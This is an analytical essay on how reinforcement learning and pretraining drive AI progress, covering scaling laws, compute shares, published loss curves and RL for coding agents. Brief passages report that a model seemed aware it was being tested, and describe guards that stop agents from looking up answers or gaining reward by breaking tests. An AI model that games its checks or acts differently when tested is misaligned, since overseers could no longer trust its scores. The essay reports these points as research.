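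A later experiment suggests that predictions are less reliable outside the subject a model trains on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They used the first 200 steps to fit an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

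Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off and followed the S-curve better. Predictions held up well for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but varied much more for coding and planning. A company therefore can't tell from a good fit to existing data whether its next tenfold increase in RL will bring the usual gain or very little.

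### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The curves so far all start from a fixed base model, but a company also has to decide how good a base to build before it starts RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied this choice using chess, where researchers can afford to train many models from scratch. It pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

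From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the researchers derived a joint scaling law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, and C_RL is the RL compute. The first term, f(L), is the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and depends on the pretraining loss L. The second term adds g points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope g depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T.

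More pretraining therefore helps in two ways. It lowers the loss, which raises the score at any given amount of RL, and it increases the gain in score from each further tenfold increase in RL. At the reference level of 10²⁰ operations, ranking the models by loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by score after RL, with a correlation of magnitude 0.99. The correlation between the slope (the gain per tenfold increase in RL) and the logarithm of the token count was 0.84.

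Suppose two models score 40% and 50% at the reference level of RL compute, and gain 8 and 10 points respectively for each tenfold increase. With a hundredth of the RL compute, they would score 24% and 30%. The better base model's advantage therefore grows from 6 points to 10 as RL compute increases, and the extra 4 points can't be attributed to either stage of training alone. The same kind of interaction makes it impossible to assign RL a single share of past progress.

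Researchers can also use the law to search for the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. In experiments with 20-million-parameter models, RL's best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the researchers combined their law with the Chinchilla rule and let model size vary too, the best RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. But when models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL added little for the larger ones, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

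These percentages probably shouldn't guide anyone's plans for a leading model. The search stopped at 10²¹ operations, and Ord puts the pretraining of recent leading models at around 10²⁵, 10,000 times more. The law uses a straight line because most of the runs ended before they levelled off, so it has no ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models already scored close to one, so their slopes came out too low. Chess also needs only 81 different tokens and no knowledge of the world. The researchers say the numbers aren't predictions for language models.

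*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about larger budgets. In its mathematical model, pretraining always gets the largest share of compute, and RL's best share rises with the budget at first but later falls. RL should also get more when the worked steps used for fine-tuning contain more errors, presumably because RL doesn't have to imitate those steps. The model and the earlier result both imply that RL should get a growing share over some range of budgets, but neither shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic is within that range.

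Evidence from outside chess also supports the finding that better pretraining improves the results of RL. The chess researchers repeated the test with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and found the same two effects. Cursor reports that reducing the pretraining loss also improved later RL on Composer 2, whose base model has about a trillion parameters. Pretraining and RL are therefore partly complements, so a company that stops improving one will get less from the other.

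### What can a model learn from one bit?

Ord's theory is that RL uses compute badly because it provides little information per token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens with a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit, while pretraining provides about 3 bits per token. According to the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the next token carries about 16 bits for a model that knows nothing, and about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. Context makes most tokens far more predictable, which reduces this to a few bits. As a check, Ord estimates that GPT-4's parameters take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so it had room to store about 3 bits from each.

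This theory doesn't directly explain the shallow slope on OpenAI's chart. If RL always provided 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining, its curve would rise just as steeply but lie about 4.5 orders of magnitude further to the right. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Longer attempts could have that effect. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. That would be enough to produce the difference Ord found, but companies limit the length of attempts, so this may not describe what OpenAI did.

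The other weakness, which Ord concedes, is that the theory counts every bit as equally useful, although the bit about success is nearly always relevant to the task. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during RL, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits on whether they were correct. At 3 bits per token, a model would get that many bits from pretraining on fewer than 2 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 16% to 78%, which nobody would expect from a dozen extra novels. Some of that gain came from learning to use the right format and to think for longer, but the example still shows that the number of bits is a poor guide to what a model learns.

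A relevant bit of feedback can still be hard to use, because it doesn't show which of 10,000 tokens deserve the credit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which a model might call a tool that doesn't exist and then carry on successfully. One mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give those new probabilities without the hint. This adds a signal for each token of the faulty message to the reward for the whole attempt. The limit of one bit applies to plain right-or-wrong rewards, which companies have found ways to supplement.

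### How much compute goes into RL?

Any estimate of future returns depends on how much RL compute companies already use. Ord notes that companies are reluctant to disclose this, and the public figures measure different things. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate post-training for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for Grok 4 is Ord's reading of a chart that xAI showed at the launch. The figures for Cursor's models come from Digital Applied and from Cursor's product page, *Composer*.

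| Model | What the figure covers | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 3.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | Post-training | Probably under 5% |
| Qwen, early 2026 | Post-training | About 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training | More than 10% |
| Grok 4 | RL | About the same |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training | More than pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 | All of Cursor's own training | About 5.7 times the compute behind its base |

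The last figure follows from Cursor's statement that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for the Kimi model it started from. The 85% includes further next-token training on that model, so RL's share is smaller by an unknown amount. Cursor is also a special case because it started with a free base model and could spend its whole budget on later training.

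Outsiders know roughly how much OpenAI's RL compute has grown, but not the absolute amount. It rose about tenfold from o1 to o3, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar leap from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord's figures for the o3 increase, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, are only illustrative. Kourabi and Patel state that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base, and that post-training and more RL compute alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. They give no evidence for the shared base beyond their own reporting, and "post-training" includes more than RL.

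The table can't be read as a steady trend, because it mixes companies, definitions and units. Even in a single training run, RL may take up a larger share of GPU-hours than of arithmetic operations, because chips can sit idle while they wait for long answers to finish. SemiAnalysis projects that post-training and RL will take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power in late 2026, but that figure covers whole companies, not single models. Still, the evidence suggests that RL went from a few percent of pretraining compute in early 2025 to a major use of compute at some companies.

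### When RL stops being cheap

As RL's share grows, the same tenfold increase costs much more. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, the whole training run costs 1 + r, and a tenfold increase in RL raises that to 1 + 10r:

| RL compared with pretraining | Total compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
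| From 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, the extra training in each row improves performance as much as letting the model think 3.2 times as long, so the model can reach the same performance with about 68% fewer tokens. In the first row, the extra training takes 9% as much compute as pretraining. It therefore saves compute overall if serving the model would otherwise take more than about 13% as much compute as pretraining. In the third row, serving the model would have to take more than 13 times as much compute as pretraining.

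Ord concluded in late 2025 that RL compute had grown perhaps a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase was out of reach. In October, he thought ten times more RL might produce one more jump beyond GPT-5. In November, he thought 10 or 100 times more might produce "another jump or two". After that, he argued, scaling would no longer be cheap.

Progress hasn't slowed since. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 13 points a year until at least June 2026, and METR's time horizons have been doubling faster than before. But this is weak evidence against Ord's forecast, which allowed for some further gains and concerned cheap scaling of RL, not progress from every source. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve much faster in early 2026, which could have kept overall progress going even if each extra unit of RL compute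 was producing smaller gains.

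## What has better pretraining contributed?

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's finished models became far more capable while its base models hardly got better at predicting text. In 2026 the base models began to improve quickly as well. Outsiders could only guess at this until November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anthropic published the losses of its own models on December 4.

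### OpenAI's losses

The first two losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心. Raising e to minus the loss gives the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 37% |
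| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

These small differences compound over a passage. The drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra makes the correct text more than a million times as probable over 100 tokens.

The loss fell by only about 0.008 in the two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, then by more than ten times as much over the next 19 months. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the released models. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

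Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the slow line overstates the improvement in the middle years. GPT-4.5 was the only clear improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet capabilities were improving faster in those years, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Pretraining research can advance even when the loss stays flat, because a company can use better methods either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss at a quarter to an eighth of the size, by tmychow's estimate. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates, which would reveal these savings. Cheaper base models also help RL, because the model has to generate all its own rollouts. If running a model costs a quarter as much, the same money buys four times as many attempts.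 Some of the pretraining progress from 2023 to 2025 may therefore have benefited users by making more RL possible.

### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki thinks developers create intelligence by training a predictor on a very large body of text, rather than by building one skill at a time, and that most of their other methods make use of the intelligence that results. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge, fine-tuning and RL let it access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply it.

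Pachocki supports the argument by matching capabilities to losses. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI kept up its 2026 pace, it would go from 0.732 to about 0.70 in two or three months.

The match was visible only afterwards, though. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The mathematical results also depended on more than the base model. According to overfeed.news' summary, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, so the loss can't measure improvement in long reasoning. To show that pretraining was responsible for the mathematical results, OpenAI would have to give a base model from the 0.90 era the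 same RL and the same time to think.

Kaplan agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is to using it to measure the finished model, because it leaves out everything that RL adds. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. This is compatible with Pachocki's argument, because a good base model can guarantee a certain level of ability while RL determines how far above that the finished model gets.

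### Why did the loss start to fall quickly?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the bend in the curve came from a backlog at OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, using computing power that had built up. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, right around the bend. The timing is plausible, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be shown to be better, and criticises METR for leaving this one out.

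The backlog would have to be large. The loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. At that rate, it would have fallen from GPT-4.5's level to about 0.85 by November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.76. OpenAI must have found improvements that GPT-4.5 lacked, used much more compute, or both. The loss had also dropped by a large amount before, falling by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Another explanation, that AI systems were speeding up OpenAI's research, fits the start of the change poorly. If a model came out in March 2026 after months of pretraining, researchers had to choose its data and design in 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. METR also thinks other factors mattered more at Anthropic in late 2025. AI help is a more plausible explanation for the models that followed. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of new training algorithms,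 discovered partly with AI's help, could come as early as 2027, so he seems to expect the larger effect later.

If the pace comes from a backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, but if it comes from AI assistance, the loss should keep falling at least as fast. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the 2026 pace. But companies usually have a better model in development, so this one doesn't show which explanation is right.

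Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used its own code as the test text, and newer models train more heavily on code, so they may have improved more on that text than on language in general. Ivanov's comparison of losses on different kinds of text weakens the objection, but it covered only open-weight models, not OpenAI's own.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also admits it had only a small amount of held-out text, but he doubts that the bend is an artefact. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses together. It would bend the curve only if it happened to suit the newer models.

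OpenAI's change of tokenizer can't have caused a bend in 2026, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024. It could have hidden earlier progress, though, if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.958, because the same total loss would be averaged over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be a real improvement of about 0.05 that the chart doesn't show.

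### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's series is a partial check, because it comes from different models and different text. 机器之心 lists these values from Kaplan's charts, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Date | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
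| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

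Anthropic and OpenAI use different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then.

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which reached 0.250 in April 2026, the loss fell by 0.020 a year. It fell another 0.013 by Fable 5.2, or 0.031 a year using 机器之心's September date for the model and 0.022 using November, when Anthropic announced it. The pace therefore rose by about half at most. Including the unreleased models raises it to 0.043 a year, but that isn't quite a fair comparison because all the earlier points are releases. Anthropic's curve is weak evidence for a sudden change across the industry. It fits better with gw's view that something particular to OpenAI had held its pretraining back.

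Larger training runs don't seem to explain Anthropic's progress. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far less. That limit is only about five times a common outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms, although companies still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

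Kaplan also describes ways to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test on text formatted differently from the training data. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could still be brilliant at everything else. Kaplan and Ivanov worry about companies evading a limit, but an innocent change of method could shift a company's losses in the same way. Small movements in either series are therefore weak evidence that the models got better or worse.

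Better pretraining may also affect how models behave after RL. Anthropic post-trained four models together and scored them for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. Models with stronger bases scored lower: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

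### How much capability did the lower loss bring?

Across the seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, loss fell by 0.025 and the capability score rose by 16 points, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. In 2024 and early 2025, by contrast, Anthropic gained 10 points with no change in loss. However, nearly everything improved over those months of 2026, including RL, so we can't tell from the correlation which change raised the scores. Post-training evidently still mattered, since Fable 5.1 scored almost 5 points above Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and the unreleased August model scored below Opus 5.5 despite having a better base.

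Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much a lower loss alone raises scores, because both models answered directly. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The actual gain was about 27, from 149 to 176.4, and RL and longer thinking presumably contributed to that too.

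So a given reduction in loss can't have kept producing the same gain on the index. Some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better post-training, or each further reduction in loss may add less. If Ord is right, part of OpenAI's improvement may also be specific to code. The fast fall in loss didn't speed up OpenAI's progress on this index. The company gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss was nearly flat, and 27 points in the next 19 months.

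Ivanov's regression remains the most direct estimate of pretraining's share. If open-weight models still improve at 52% of their overall pace when loss is held fixed, the other 48% comes from better base models. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in scores among models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

The 48% could be too high. Developers that can afford an excellent base model can probably also afford more RL and better training tasks, and the regression would attribute some of the resulting gains to the base model. The figure could also be too low, because better pretraining data may help a model answer questions without making it much better at predicting a fixed set of text.

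### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured pretraining progress without using the loss. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network's design and training procedure) and a public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger set of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful.

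Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing losses on a fixed text would have favored models whose training data resembled it. They then calculated how much less compute the newer methods needed to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ operations, the 12.0-fold gain from better data and the 3.7-fold gain from better models multiply to roughly 44-fold over six years, or almost a doubling every year.

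That is a substantial contribution, and none of it came from RL, but it is unclear how much of it applies to the largest models. Patel and Han used at most about a millionth of the compute now used to train a leading model, and they expect careful filtering to matter less for larger models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, whereas a large model has room to absorb almost anything useful. Better designs probably matter more than the 3.7 figure indicates, because their main benefit was to make very large training runs possible. Techniques that keep training stable or save memory do little for a small model that would have trained well without them.

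The experiment also left out synthetic data, which companies now use widely. Patel and Han think the main source of pretraining progress could stall if synthetic text can't really extend the supply of human writing. If it can, AI may speed up that progress. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

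If an RL-trained model writes or selects that synthetic text, RL also helps lower the next model's loss, but a loss chart would show this only as an improvement in pretraining.

### Was pretraining only paused?

Some forecasters argued in 2025 that RL was giving progress a one-time boost. RL compute was growing very fast because it had started from almost nothing, and once it caught up with pretraining, it could grow only as fast as companies' total compute. They thought pretraining progress had only paused. Since GPT-4, companies had used its gains to make models cheaper, and base models would start improving again when larger data centres opened in 2026. Ord's argument that RL would soon stop being cheap supports their forecast about RL.

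The prediction about pretraining came true at OpenAI, but the expected reason, larger models, seems at best incomplete. Larger models need suitable hardware both for training and for serving users. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expected Google's Ironwood chips to let Google and Anthropic serve the next size of flagship model in 2026 and 2027. He expected OpenAI to be able to offer such models to all its users only when enough of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems were running, mostly in 2029. Yet OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen sharply without those systems, and Anthropic reached the frontier with training runs that were modest by forecasters' standards. More efficient methods appear to have produced much of the improvement that people expected from larger models.

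The one-time boost is harder to test. Capability kept rising quickly in 2026, but pretraining was also improving, which could have hidden a shrinking contribution from RL. A test therefore has to compare models with similarly good base models. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which presumably uses the same base as GPT-5.5, scored 161.7 in April 2026, a difference of 24 points. The earlier step from GPT-4o to o3 had added 18 points at nearly equal loss. If the same change would add as much to GPT-4.5's better base, about 6 of the 24 points came from whatever OpenAI did after o3.

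That would mean a large jump from the first reasoning models, followed by roughly 6 points a year from improvements outside pretraining, close to Ivanov's 6.9 for open-weight models. The OpenAI estimate is fragile, because a difference of 0.01 between the two losses would change it by about 3 points. Both estimates suggest that the boost shrank but continued, and neither separates the effect of RL from the effects of longer thinking or better training data.

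## Does RL explain the progress of agents?

An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. Ordinary text contains relatively few records of someone running a command, reading the error and trying something else, so it seems natural to credit RL with teaching models to do this. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) write in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* that post-training, and RL in particular, brings out the ability of pretrained models to work as coding agents. Several open experiments test this by comparing a model's scores before and after RL.

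### How an agent trains on a software task

A typical training task starts from a real change that a developer made to a program, along with tests and an issue describing the bug or missing feature. Kourabi and Patel describe how a public project, SWE-rebench, turns such changes into tasks automatically. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails on the old code, the change makes every failing test pass, and no other test breaks. Of 450,000 changes, 21,336 (about 5%) passed these and other filters and became tasks. Other projects create tasks by having a model plant bugs in working code.

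Training on one of these tasks goes as follows:

1. The system copies the repository (the program's files) into an isolated environment and gives the model the issue, but not the tests that will grade the fix.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command, for example to open a file, edit it or run the program. The scaffold runs the command and shows the model the output.
3. The model continues in this way, sometimes for more than a hundred steps, until it submits its change or reaches a limit.
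4. A program runs the hidden tests and gives the whole attempt one reward.
5. The RL algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It leaves out the text that came from the tools.

With a pass-or-fail reward, many attempts provide no signal. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four attempts at each task, each limited to 150 turns and 90 minutes. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, all four attempts fail 81% of the time. Early in training, about a fifth of attempts also ran out of time or turns, often because the model kept writing and revising its own tests. But 24% of these unfinished attempts had already fixed the bug, so the researchers began to grade the code they left and gave half the usual reward if it passed. They also blocked two commands that could have let the model look up the real fix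 in the project's history.

Partial credit also provides more signal. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used this rule for tasks in a repository:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{new checks passed}}{\text{all new checks}} & \text{if every old test still passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks earns a reward of 0.25. If it breaks any of the program's existing tests, it earns 0 even if it passes all 12 new checks, so the model can't gain reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

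Longer tasks still make RL harder, because a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps helped. In *To Critic or Not to Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward along the way. In a simple simulated control task with 5 actions, GRPO needed only 4 attempts per update to beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on those predictions. With 200 actions, it needed 65,536 to catch up. When the researchers trained agents to use a terminal, PPO led at 128 attempts per update and GRPO caught up by 2,048, though they ran each of these settings only once.

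### Scores before and after RL

SWE-RL, an early open project from 2025, rewarded a model for writing a fix similar to the real one, which doesn't require running code. DeepSWE-Preview, another early open project from that year, trained Qwen3-32B with RL alone, in environments that did run the code. Companies then gathered far more tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train DeepSeek-V3.2. The model solves 73% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, but that score doesn't show how much the RL tasks contributed.

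The 2026 experiments below do give scores from before and after RL. Song and colleagues trained the two models tested on SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code.

| Model | Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, already fine-tuned | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, already fine-tuned | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
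| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | DeepSWE (a benchmark unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

RL raised every score, mostly by 4 to 15 points. Cursor used 20 times more RL on Composer 1.5 and gained about 6 and 8 points, which is in the same range. The 42.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably a little high because it is the highest point on a training curve.

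In the *SWE-Master* experiment, the gain from imitation was about 14 times as large as the gain from RL. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B originally solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, although that score comes from a slightly different scaffold. Fine-tuning on successful attempts by two stronger models raised it to 57.8%, and RL added 3.6 points. But one of the stronger models was GLM-4.6, and Kourabi and Patel believe that RL environments played a huge part in its improvement. So some of what Qwen learned by imitation probably came from another company's RL.

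RL can also fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. Mehta and colleagues succeeded with only 1,700 tasks, but they started with a trillion-parameter model that could already solve most of SWE-Bench Pro. As with mathematics, RL seems to need a model that already succeeds, or nearly succeeds, some of the time.

### What did Kimi learn?

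Kimi K2.7 Code was often close to a solution before the extra RL. In the researchers' own test on DeepSWE, the model failed 83 of 113 tasks, but in half of those failures, its code passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of the 137 tests failed. After the extra RL, it passed all 137.

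Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts, one from before RL and one from after, at tasks that the model solved only after RL. The earlier version tended to drop a requirement, test only the cases its own code already handled, break something that used to work, or rely on an unchecked assumption. The trained version checked its work more independently. One task required a program to decompress files but provided no tool to make test files, so the trained version first wrote a compressor and used it to test its decompressor. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that RL taught it how to finish a job.

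Working for longer doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The median attempt on DeepSWE took 150 steps before RL and 98 afterwards, and on Terminal-Bench 3 the median dropped from 102 steps to 78. The researchers didn't report whether the number of tokens also fell.

The size of the gains is less certain. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which makes the training tasks. They ran each benchmark only once, and repeating a test can change a score by several points: they measured the original model at 26.5% on DeepSWE, while the public leaderboard lists 31.0%. The large gain on SWE-Marathon came from solving 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1. Taken together, the gains are still statistically significant, including on benchmarks released after the researchers collected the training tasks. But Kimi K2.7 Code was already a finished coding model, so the experiment measures only what extra RL added.

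### Is it the model or the scaffold?

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Song and colleagues list results for several models in one widely used scaffold, OpenHands:

| Model in OpenHands | Training for software tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None listed | 6.2% |
| SWE-Gym-32B, from the same model | Fine-tuning | 20.6% |
| Skywork-SWE-32B, from the same model | Fine-tuning | 38.0% |
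| SA-SWE-32B, from Qwen3-32B | RL | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | None listed | 51.6% |

Fine-tuning, rather than RL, made one model about six times as successful without a new scaffold, so better scaffolds can't be the whole explanation for the progress of agents. The results for SA-SWE-32B don't show how much RL contributed, because the table has no score for Qwen3-32B before training. Qwen3-Coder got the highest score without further training by other researchers, but Alibaba may already have used RL on it.

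Comparisons of one model in several scaffolds are harder to interpret. Kimi-Dev-72B scored 48.6% in SWE-agent, which lets a model choose its own steps, and 60.4% in Agentless, which takes it through a fixed procedure. The higher score used 40 attempts per problem, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the 12-point difference. When Song and colleagues gave their RL-trained model eight attempts at each problem and had another model choose the best fix, its score rose from 61.4% to 70.8%, a larger gain than RL had given it. Better tools for navigating a large program made the team's agents more efficient but hardly changed how many problems they solved.

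Gains from RL should disappear in a new scaffold if the model has only learned to use the one it trained in. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi with RL in a simple scaffold that offers only a command line, then tested it in two others it had not trained in. It gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 scaffold, and also improved on SWE-Marathon in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Terminal-Bench baseline came from another organisation's tests, but a gain of that size suggests that most of the skill isn't specific to one scaffold.

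### Are gains largest where practice is cheap?

If RL is responsible for the progress of agents, they should improve most at tasks where results are easy to check and attempts are easy to repeat. Dwarkesh Patel uses this idea in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* to explain why agents had been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and apps than to write code. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, but a company can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. With code, the company can give each agent an identical copy of a repository. Patel calls this property of code "grindability".

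Patel and AJ had described similar practical problems a year earlier. Agents on real websites unpredictably run into CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots, and each attempt needs a browser that stays connected for a long time. AI companies therefore buy imitation websites. Kourabi and Patel put the price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. OpenAI can easily afford the total of several million dollars, so price alone can't explain the delay. The harder problem may be making copies that are varied and realistic enough.

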